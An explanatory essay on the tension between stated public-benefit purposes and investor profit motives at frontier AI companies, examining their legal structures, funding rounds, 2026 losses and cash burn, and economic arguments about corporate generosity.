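# Philanthropic and profit motives in companies building frontier AI, and the part played by loss-making firms and their investors

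## Background: the companies, their stated purposes and who pays for them

A frontier AI firm trains artificial intelligence models that are as capable as the best of the day, or nearly so. Training means running enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a program while adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its output is useful. This can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and few companies can afford it. The best-known frontier firms are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China.

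Several of these companies describe their purpose as a charity would. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three profess to benefit humanity and start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. Yet most of their money comes from investors who expect a profit. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new funding from a long list of investors headed by Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. OpenAI's revenue was then $2 billion a month, so the funding equalled about five years of sales at that rate.

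The philanthropic and profit motives may agree much of the time, since a useful product can make money and do good. They conflict when, for example, another month of safety testing would mean losing customers to a rival.

### Shares, directors and legal forms

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on money (a portion of any profit the company pays out, and of the price if someone buys the company) and a vote, mainly on who sits on the board of directors. A company can issue shares that separate the two, so the people who gain from it financially may not be the people who make its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, with the same claim on money but generally no vote.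 A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of Anthropic's co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on money.

Directors oversee the company, hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interest ahead of their own. Neither duty requires them to maximize this year's profit. Judges rarely overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The board of an ordinary company can therefore pay for safety research or give to charity if it can plausibly connect the expense with the company's long-run value. It has a much weaker legal defense if it openly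 makes shareholders poorer to benefit someone else.

Lawyers call duties of this kind fiduciary, and OpenAI uses the word in its charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI uses it more loosely than lawyers do, because humanity at large cannot take disloyal directors to court the way shareholders can.

Three legal forms recur among these firms and their parents:

- An ordinary company exists for the financial benefit of its shareholders, within the law.
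- A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich and may not pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those whom the company affects.

The forms can combine, with a nonprofit owning a business. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that outside investors in such a business can share in its profits, though the nonprofit's board members cannot. OpenAI has this structure. According to its *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and can replace them at any time. When the present arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft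 roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control therefore rests on special voting rights, since its shares alone would not give it a majority.

### Six companies and their money

Google DeepMind and Meta have the simplest funding. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies that earn most of their money from advertising and can pay for AI largely out of that income, so their AI researchers do not have to persuade new investors before each large project. Both companies have public shareholders, who can sell their shares if they think the spending is unwise, although Mark Zuckerberg holds enough votes at Meta to outvote the others.

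Musk founded xAI in 2023 to make an AI that would be "truth seeking" (Fortune, 2026). By early 2026 its parent company also owned the social network X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, with much of that revenue coming from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026. xAI's owners received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, worth about $75, for each xAI share, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

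SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June 2026. The cover of its third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation with two classes of share, traded on the Nasdaq exchange. Its AI business, which includes the Grok chatbot, is now a segment called "Super Intelligence". *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put the segment's quarterly revenue at $7.56 billion, some of it from leasing computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. The segment's capital spending over the same three months was $16.44 billion, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026). The difference has to come from SpaceX's other businesses, its shareholders or its lenders.

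Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he also started. The company took outside investment for the first time in June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported from unnamed sources that it raised around 50 billion yuan, and that Liang supplied about 20 billion of it himself, more than any other backer. Liang repeatedly told the other investors that he was committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities, and that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. If that account is right, Liang openly puts a technical goal ahead of quick returns, though that goal is not necessarily philanthropic.

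Meta's stated purpose comes from a letter Zuckerberg published in July 2025, in which he uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human ability. The table lists this purpose alongside those of the other companies.

| Company | Stated purpose | Legal form, December 2026 | Main sources of money | Wording from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | Private investors, including suppliers; sales | OpenAI |
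| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | PBC with publicly traded shares; a trust elects most of its board | Private and, since November 2026, public investors; sales | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | To "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Alphabet's income, mostly from advertising | Lévesque |
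| xAI | "to understand the Universe" | Absorbed into SpaceX, a publicly traded corporation | SpaceX's other businesses, shareholders and lenders; computing leases | Fortune |
| Meta | "personal superintelligence" for everyone | Ordinary company | Advertising | Zuckerberg's letter |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Private Chinese company | Its founder, his hedge fund and, since June 2026, outside investors | Jiang |

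### From donors to investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. They explained in their first announcement that human-level AI might do society immense good or immense damage, and that they wanted to work on it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

Two worries lie behind that phrase, one about safety and the other about who benefits. A company that depends on sales may release a system before anyone understands it well, because much of the harm from a bad release would be what economists call an externality, falling on outsiders and never appearing in the company's accounts. And even a perfectly safe system could mainly serve the people who own it or can pay for it. Both worries apply even if nobody in the company is greedy, because a well-meaning manager who answers to investors would feel the same pressure.

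Donations to OpenAI fell far short of what it needed. Musk and other wealthy backers announced a commitment of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account, published during a dispute with Musk, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In early 2017 its leaders began to calculate how much computing power AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Two years later the chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion a year taken in by United Way, which describes itself as the largest privately funded nonprofit in the world. At that rate, United Way would need more than 26 years to collect what OpenAI's investors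 committed in the March 2026 funding round alone.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a ceiling on what investors could earn. It said it needed money for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, whom it wanted to attract with a stake in the firm, as other start-ups do. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By the end of 2024, the ceiling had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at the new scale "need conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares with no limit on the gain.

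Borrowing would have been a poor substitute for selling shares. Lenders want regular repayments, and a young firm that must spend heavily on training before a model earns any revenue has little money to make them. Shareholders accept the risk of losing everything in return for a share of the gains if the firm succeeds.

This history comes largely from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting each step as a necessity. Its arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it needed billions a year only if it had to build the most capable systems itself. A nonprofit that only studied other companies' models, or pressed for laws about them, could have run on donations. OpenAI's founders judged that they could do more good at the frontier, so they needed investors. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, made the same choice and sold shares from early on. By September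 2025 the company had raised more than $30 billion, according to the figures Lévesque collects.

### What investors buy

Private companies raise this money in funding rounds. The company creates new shares and negotiates a price for them with one or two lead investors, often venture capital funds, which specialise in young firms that may fail. Other investors then join on similar terms. The company's valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new.

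In February 2026, RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round* reported that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money. By the end of March, the commitments had grown from $110 billion to $122 billion. Adding this to the $730 billion gives a valuation of $852 billion after the round, so the new investors were buying about 14% of the company. Existing shareholders are left with a smaller percentage. A holder with 26% before the round, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in October 2025, would have about 22% afterwards, although the stake's dollar value would be the same.

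OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion applies the price that investors agreed to pay for one-seventh of the company to the whole of it. It does not mean that OpenAI had that much money or that anyone had offered that much for the entire company. Some of the $122 billion that investors agreed to put in was also conditional. Amazon's share was $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

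Investors in young companies usually hope to gain from a rising share price rather than from dividends. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). By the spring of 2026, shares bought at the October 2024 valuation were worth several times their purchase price on paper. To collect that gain, investors must sell their shares to another fund, to a company taking over the whole firm, or to the public once the firm lists on a stock exchange. The price depends on how much buyers expect the company to earn eventually. In this setting, the profit motive is the aim of maximizing the value of the owners' stakes, whether or not the firm makes a profit now.

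Investors can also refuse a company's terms. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November valued that company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected. These are still vast sums, but a firm that needs to raise more money must persuade its next investors, who will have views on how it spends.

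### Two questions

It helps to separate two questions. The first is what a company in this position is likely to do when serving the public costs it money. The evidence includes its accounts, its past conduct, the people it depends on and the strength of its rivals. The second is which structures, if any, could change the answer, such as a nonprofit parent, a different kind of corporation, a board that investors do not choose, or a promise to give the gains away. Someone might expect OpenAI and Anthropic to follow the market under current rules but think that better rules would hold them to their purposes. It is also possible to trust the present founders and doubt that any structure will bind their successors.

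Lévesque writes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal form. Similar behaviour by an ordinary company, a PBC under a nonprofit and a PBC with a trust is some evidence that legal form has made little difference so far. It is weaker evidence that form cannot make a difference, because there are only three cases, all three firms compete for the same chips, staff and customers, and two of the structures are very new. OpenAI's dates from October 2025, and Anthropic's has had public shareholders only since November 2026.

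## What a company's losses show about its aims

Frontier AI firms have lost so much money that some people doubt they are trying to make a profit. They reason that a company that wanted profit would have changed course by now. A company's accounts contain several kinds of loss, so it helps to specify which one is meant before testing that argument. For Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, one kind of loss was about forty times as large as another.

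### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business, such as computing, salaries and marketing, exceed its revenue. The net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. Some of those changes involve no cash. Cash burn is the cash a firm uses beyond what its business brings in.

Anthropic added its results for July to September 2026 to its prospectus about two weeks before it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

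Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on a note that converts into ten shares, when a share costs $10. The share price then rises to $30. The company now owes shares worth $300 instead of $100, and its accountants record the $200 difference as a loss. No cash has left the company. The older shareholders do bear a cost, because the investor will get ten shares for much less than the going price. But the loss appears only because investors value the company more highly than before.

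Anthropic's operating loss had more ordinary causes. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, but its operating expenses then rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. It mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or less than four cents per dollar of revenue.

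Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called Anthropic profitable despite a paper loss of about $80 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Mowshowitz set the loss aside because it came from revaluing notes that were already effectively shares, and looked at cash instead. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. The company had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of what it raised.

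Mowshowitz was writing on October 28, five days before Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter operating loss. Anthropic also had an operating loss of roughly $700 million in the first half, calculated by subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month total. A company can have an operating loss and positive cash flow at the same time if, for example, it pays employees partly in shares, which count as an expense but use no cash, or if customers pay in advance. The claim holds up by the measure Mowshowitz chose, but it describes the past, and Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far.

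Those promises came to about $895.4 billion at the time of the filing, most of it for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the total excludes. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised more by selling shares in November. At the third quarter's rate of sales, $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can keep these promises only if its sales keep growing fast or investors keep supplying money.

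### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has lost much more from its operations. As a private company, it does not publish full accounts, so the figures come from documents and people that journalists have found. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited statements that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It also recorded a charge of $41.55 billion for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), which is the same sort of paper loss as Anthropic's. Smaller items brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. The accountants assigned $21.82 billion of this to other holders of stakes in the business, leaving $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself. A writer could therefore cite OpenAI's 2025 loss as $21 billion,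 $39 billion or $60 billion, but the smallest figure best describes how the business was doing.

OpenAI's operating losses have continued in 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up almost half from the second quarter, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Adjusted losses usually leave out some expenses, most often employees' pay in shares. With that pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue.

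OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. A July presentation put its cash shortfall from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of it, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate but would cover less than half of the five-year shortfall.

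OpenAI's plan relies on revenue tripling next year, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. At the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

### How a parent company can hide a laboratory's costs

Nobody outside Alphabet can make the same calculation for Google DeepMind. Alphabet's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for 2025, places the research behind its frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities", separately from the businesses that use those models. These activities had an operating loss of more than $5.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet (2026). In the same quarter, Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion,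 and the cloud business made $6.6 billion.

The $5.3 billion is only a rough guide to what DeepMind costs, because the category also includes other central expenses. But a laboratory losing that much every quarter would use up only about a ninth of what Alphabet's two profitable divisions earn. In 2025 Alphabet returned $45.4 billion to shareholders by buying back its own shares, about as much cash as OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

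| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Profit of $40.6 billion |
| Operating result per $100 of revenue | –$3 | –$135 | +$32 |
| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion | Not public | Profit of $26.5 billion |
| Figures from | Nolan | Dina | Xinhua |

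Alphabet's figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating profit rose 30% from a year earlier, but its net profit fell 24%, largely because the shares it holds in other companies lost value after gaining in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The gap between them is probably smaller than it looks.

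### The argument from losses

The argument is that a profit-seeking firm would not keep losing money, and these firms keep losing money, so they do not seek profit. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were true.

The description of these firms as persistently loss-making fits OpenAI well but Anthropic only loosely. In any case, a profit-seeking firm can keep losing money. Alphabet pays for frontier research that brings in little money by itself because it expects the models to make search, advertising and cloud computing more valuable. Few people take this as evidence that Alphabet has lost interest in profit. An independent laboratory has no such businesses to hide the cost, so the same spending shows up as a loss.

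A calculation shows why an investor who cares only about money might pay for years of losses. Suppose a firm needs 10 (the unit doesn't matter) at the end of each of the next three years. It has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 in year ten, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The investor could earn 15% a year on other investments of similar risk, so a payment of 115 next year is worth 100 today. Economists call this adjustment discounting, and it makes a payment *t* years away worth its amount divided by 1.15<sup>*t*</sup>.

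The three years of spending have a value today of:

10/1.15 + 10/1.15² + 10/1.15³ = 22.8

The prize has a value today of:

10% × 1,000/1.15¹⁰ = 24.7

The investment is worth making, with an expected gain of 1.9. Yet the firm loses money every year before the payoff, and nine times out of ten it never makes money at all. Its accounts in year three would show only losses, even though its motive is entirely commercial.

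Suppose the managers want to spend 1 more each year on something that helps the public but brings the firm nothing, such as research given away to rivals. That costs 2.3 in today's money, which is more than the whole expected gain. An investor with the same information and no interest in the public benefit would refuse.

| The investor's view | Value of the prize | Value of the costs | Expected gain |
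| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance, no spending on public benefit | 24.7 | 22.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% chance, 1 a year on public benefit | 24.7 | 25.1 | –0.4 |
| 11% chance, 1 a year on public benefit | 27.2 | 25.1 | 2.1 |
| 15% chance, 1 a year on public benefit | 37.1 | 25.1 | 12.0 |

Slack is the money or freedom managers have to pursue other aims without losing their funding or their jobs. In this example, the firm has enough slack to spend about 0.8 a year on the public, or 8% of its budget. It has less if the founders have already used the expected gain to negotiate a higher price for their shares. A firm can therefore run enormous losses and still have very little room for generosity, because its investors have agreed to pay for one particular gamble, and the expected return barely justifies the investment.

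However, investors are less exact than the example suggests. The extra spending raises the chance of success needed to break even from 10% to 10.2%, and nobody can estimate an AI company's prospects that precisely. An investor who liked the founders would hardly notice the difference, and one who disliked the extra spending could not prove that it made the investment a bad one. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that investors don't need to leave much slack than that they leave none.

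It also covers only spending that brings the firm nothing. If safety testing attracted enough cautious customers to raise the chance of success from 10% to about 10.9%, it would pay for itself, and a purely selfish investor would fund it. The amount a company spends on safety therefore does not show how much profit it has given up.

Losses do not prove a profit motive, because a philanthropic laboratory would also have to buy chips and pay researchers before it sold anything. How a company spends the money is a little more informative. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, but that figure does not separate work on safety from work on more capable models. Zitron found that its spending on sales and marketing rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. This suggests that OpenAI is competing hard for customers, although a philanthropic firm that wanted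 its product to reach many people might advertise too.

### Investors' losses as users' gains

A better reason for optimism about loss-making firms is that users benefit from the investors' money whatever anyone's intentions. When investors cover part of the cost of a service, users pay less than the service costs to provide, and they keep that benefit even if the investors never make the profit they hoped for.

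Amazon lost $39 million in 2012 on sales of $61 billion. When it reported falling profits in January 2013, its share price rose anyway, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias described the company in *Slate* as "a charitable organization being run by elements of the investment community" for consumers' benefit. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, quoted the remark in his next letter to shareholders and disagreed. He argued that treating customers well earned their trust and future business, so shareholders would also do well in the long run.

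Bezos turned out to be right about the shareholders. Amazon's operating profit in 2024 was about $69 billion, and by then its customers had already had years of low prices and quick delivery. But OpenAI's investors have to keep putting in new money, whereas Amazon's were mostly giving up profits they might have had sooner. Amazon's business already brought in more than $4 billion of cash in 2012, and the company was choosing to reinvest it.

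The economist William Nordhaus found that users usually get most of the benefit of new technology even without a subsidy. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he examined how much of the productivity gains in American business from 1948 to 2001 turned into extra profits for innovators and how much turned into lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the value they created. They captured only a small share at the start, and competitors soon reduced it by copying or improving on their ideas.

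If AI follows the same pattern, a firm could pursue only profit and still leave about 98% of the value to others. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across a whole economy over half a century, and it includes innovations that almost anyone could copy. A company that controls scarce chips, or has a model nobody can match, might keep far more. If OpenAI kept only 2%, its $852 billion valuation in March would imply benefits of about $42 trillion to everyone else. That might be true, but investors may also have paid too much or expected OpenAI to keep much more than 2%.

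Today's AI users seem to be getting a subsidy, though a less direct one than the total losses suggest. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion and its "cost of revenue", roughly the cost of delivering its services, was $7.5 billion. On those figures, customers as a group more than covered the cost of serving them, while investors paid for the research and marketing. Users still benefit from that spending because the research produced the models they use.

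AI prices have mostly fallen so far, though the most obvious worry is that a firm which prices low to win customers will raise its prices once they depend on it. OpenAI's "aggressive price cuts" helped its sales recover in the third quarter, Dina reported, and Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue growth to lower prices and discounts between the second and third quarters. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model.

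However, a customer's bill can rise while the list price stays the same. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's newer models split the same passage into about 30% more tokens, so a customer who pays the same price per token pays about 30% more to process it. Whether this is worse value depends on how much better the newer models are.

Companies can also make money from someone other than the user. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort". By August it was on course for $1 billion a year in advertising revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). People can still use ChatGPT for free, but OpenAI now has a reason to keep them using it longer and to care about what advertisers want. These incentives may be a more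 sensitive matter in a chatbot that people ask about their health or marriage than on a page of search results.

Amazon shows how this can develop. The annual price of its Prime membership in the United States rose from $79 in 2005 to $139 in 2022. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, sued the company, alleging that it had used its dominance to overcharge sellers and crowd its search results with advertisements. Amazon denies this. Low prices raise a separate concern if they drive out competitors, because customers then have nowhere else to go if prices rise. American courts generally treat low prices as unlawful only if they are below cost and the firm has a realistic chance of recovering its losses afterwards. That chance looks poor at the moment for AI laboratories, because several well-funded ones are competing for the same customers, but it would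 improve if some of them ran out of money.

More importantly, the argument about users' gains counts only users. A cheap AI agent that does the work of ten employees may benefit a business but harm those employees. The victim of a fraud written with a chatbot gets no benefit from the subsidy. When a product harms outsiders, selling it below cost increases the harm, because people use more of it than they would if they paid the full cost. This is particularly awkward for AI firms because several were founded on the belief that the technology could do enormous damage to people who never chose to use it. Whether that belief is right has little to do with how much customers enjoy the product.

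### Whether over-optimistic investors leave room for generosity

The investors in the worked example judged the odds correctly, but real investors may be too optimistic, which could give a firm far more freedom. Suppose the true chance of winning the prize is 10% but investors believe it is 15%. They value the prize at 37.1, while the costs are 22.8. The managers could add about 6 a year for public benefit, raising the original budget by more than half, and the investors would still expect a profit. The investors would then be paying for real slack without meaning to.

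Anthropic held $146.6 billion, more than 250 times its operating loss for the quarter, and OpenAI has enough money to cover perhaps three years of cash burn. Either company could therefore delay a model by a month without asking investors for new funding. A firm with only a few weeks of cash left might have to release a model whatever its managers thought of the risks.

But optimism also makes investors think they give up more by being generous. If they believe success is likely, they will also tend to think that another billion spent on training is worth a lot and that a delay would lose them more. They may tolerate some public-spirited spending because they feel rich, or object to it because they think the money could have earned so much elsewhere. Rival firms can raise money from the same investors, so if one company uses its easy funding to be careful, a competitor may use its own to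 buy more chips.

Investors' optimism can also fade before the spending ends. OpenAI has already had to reduce the size and price of its latest funding round. Dina reports that two investors told the *Financial Times* it might have to go public at a valuation below the reduced figure of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. A company that had planned its safety work around investors' enthusiasm would then have to decide whether it could do without that work. Large long-term contracts make the decision harder, because a firm cannot easily cancel the computing it has promised to buy but can stop most voluntary spending at once.

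Managers can also shape what investors expect. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If so, some people who bought shares in November may have expected ordinary commercial behaviour and could feel misled by anything else. With a franker prospectus, Anthropic might have raised less money but had more freedom in how to use it. Even then, managers could use that freedom for higher pay, a larger company or a favourite project that helps nobody else, so the outcome depends a good deal on the managers' own aims.

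## What a philanthropic motive is, and how to tell whether a company has one

A company has a philanthropic motive if the people who run it would give up some expected financial gain for the good of people outside it. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) uses "prosocial" in much the same sense, for market actors that pursue social goals even when they earn less by doing so. Doing good is not enough to show a philanthropic motive, because a company that cared only about money would also cure a disease if the cure were profitable.

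Outsiders can therefore see the motive only when serving the public good is expensive for the company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made this point about Anthropic shortly before its share sale, in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but nothing obliged the company to follow it.

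The motive also comes in degrees. A chief executive might give up $1 million to spare strangers $100 million of harm, but refuse to give up $50 million for the same result. It is more useful to ask how much a company would give up, and for how large a benefit, than whether it is philanthropic.

### Other reasons to behave well

Some safety work pays for itself. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a model that does not leak its customers' data. *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from business contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". A company therefore needs generosity only for the precautions that customers won't pay for.

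A good reputation can also earn back what a company spends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. This may well raise standards across the industry, as Amodei wants. But responsible practices also help Anthropic hire scarce researchers, so a rival with no concern for the public might adopt them too.

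Other people give up money because they would rather have power or a place in history. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, quotes an Anthropic investor who thought Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The profile portrays him as uninterested in ordinary business rules and unmoved by investors' complaints. It also reports that he has long feared that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. This is decent evidence that Amodei does not care mainly about money, but weaker evidence of what he does care about. An executive who is indifferent to money could be worse for the public than a greedy one, because customers and investors have less influence over him.

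A sincere belief that the company's own success is good for the public is the hardest motive to tell apart from the others. RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic this way in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your company builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Dropping out would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A philanthropist who believed this would raise money, buy chips and hire researchers as eagerly as someone who wanted only to get rich.

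However, the calculation leaves out how much one company's effort speeds up the others. If a slower race would raise the rival's odds from 60% to 85%, dropping out becomes the better choice. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this objection to Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the strategy spurs competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

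One sign of a sincere belief would be a willingness to let someone else win. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. This is an unusual promise for a company. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so the promise would never take effect if OpenAI trusted only itself.

### Whose money it is

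Suppose a company really does give something up. Someone has to bear the cost, and it may not be the person who chose to be generous. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, distinguish three accounts of what companies are doing when they act responsibly:

- **Taking a longer view.** The company accepts lower profits now because it expects higher ones later.
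- **Delegated giving.** Investors, customers or employees want to do some good and are willing to pay for it, and the company does it on their behalf.
- **Insiders' giving.** Managers or directors support causes they favour themselves, whether or not the people who bear the cost agree.

A single act can fit all three explanations. Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations may help it recruit, may be what the employees wanted instead of higher pay, and may reflect the founders' own values. Readers of its accounts could not tell which explanations apply, because the expense would be the same in each case.

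The economist Milton Friedman objected to insiders' giving in a famous magazine article, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). His argument has five main premises:

1. An executive works for the owners of a business and should run it as they wish.
2. The owners generally want to make as much money as possible, within the law and ordinary ethics.
3. "Social responsibility" means something only if it requires an executive to act against the owners' interest, for example by cutting pollution further than the law or the company's own interest requires. The executive is then spending other people's money: the shareholders', or the customers' and employees' if prices rise or wages fall.
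4. Taking people's money for a public purpose and deciding how to spend it amounts to taxation, which is a job for elected governments.
5. Executives know their own business but have no special knowledge of social problems. If they are too generous, shareholders can dismiss them and customers can go elsewhere.

Friedman concluded that companies should pursue profit within the rules, and that owners who want to do good should do it with their own money. He also suspected that much talk of social responsibility was a "cloak" for things companies did for profit anyway.

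The second premise is weakest for OpenAI and Anthropic. Friedman accepted that people might set up a corporation, such as a hospital, for a charitable purpose, and that its manager should then aim to provide the service. Both companies state a public purpose in their founding documents, so their investors had notice of it. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 has little reason to complain that the company gives some weight to humanity. How much weight is less clear, and most buyers probably expected to make money.

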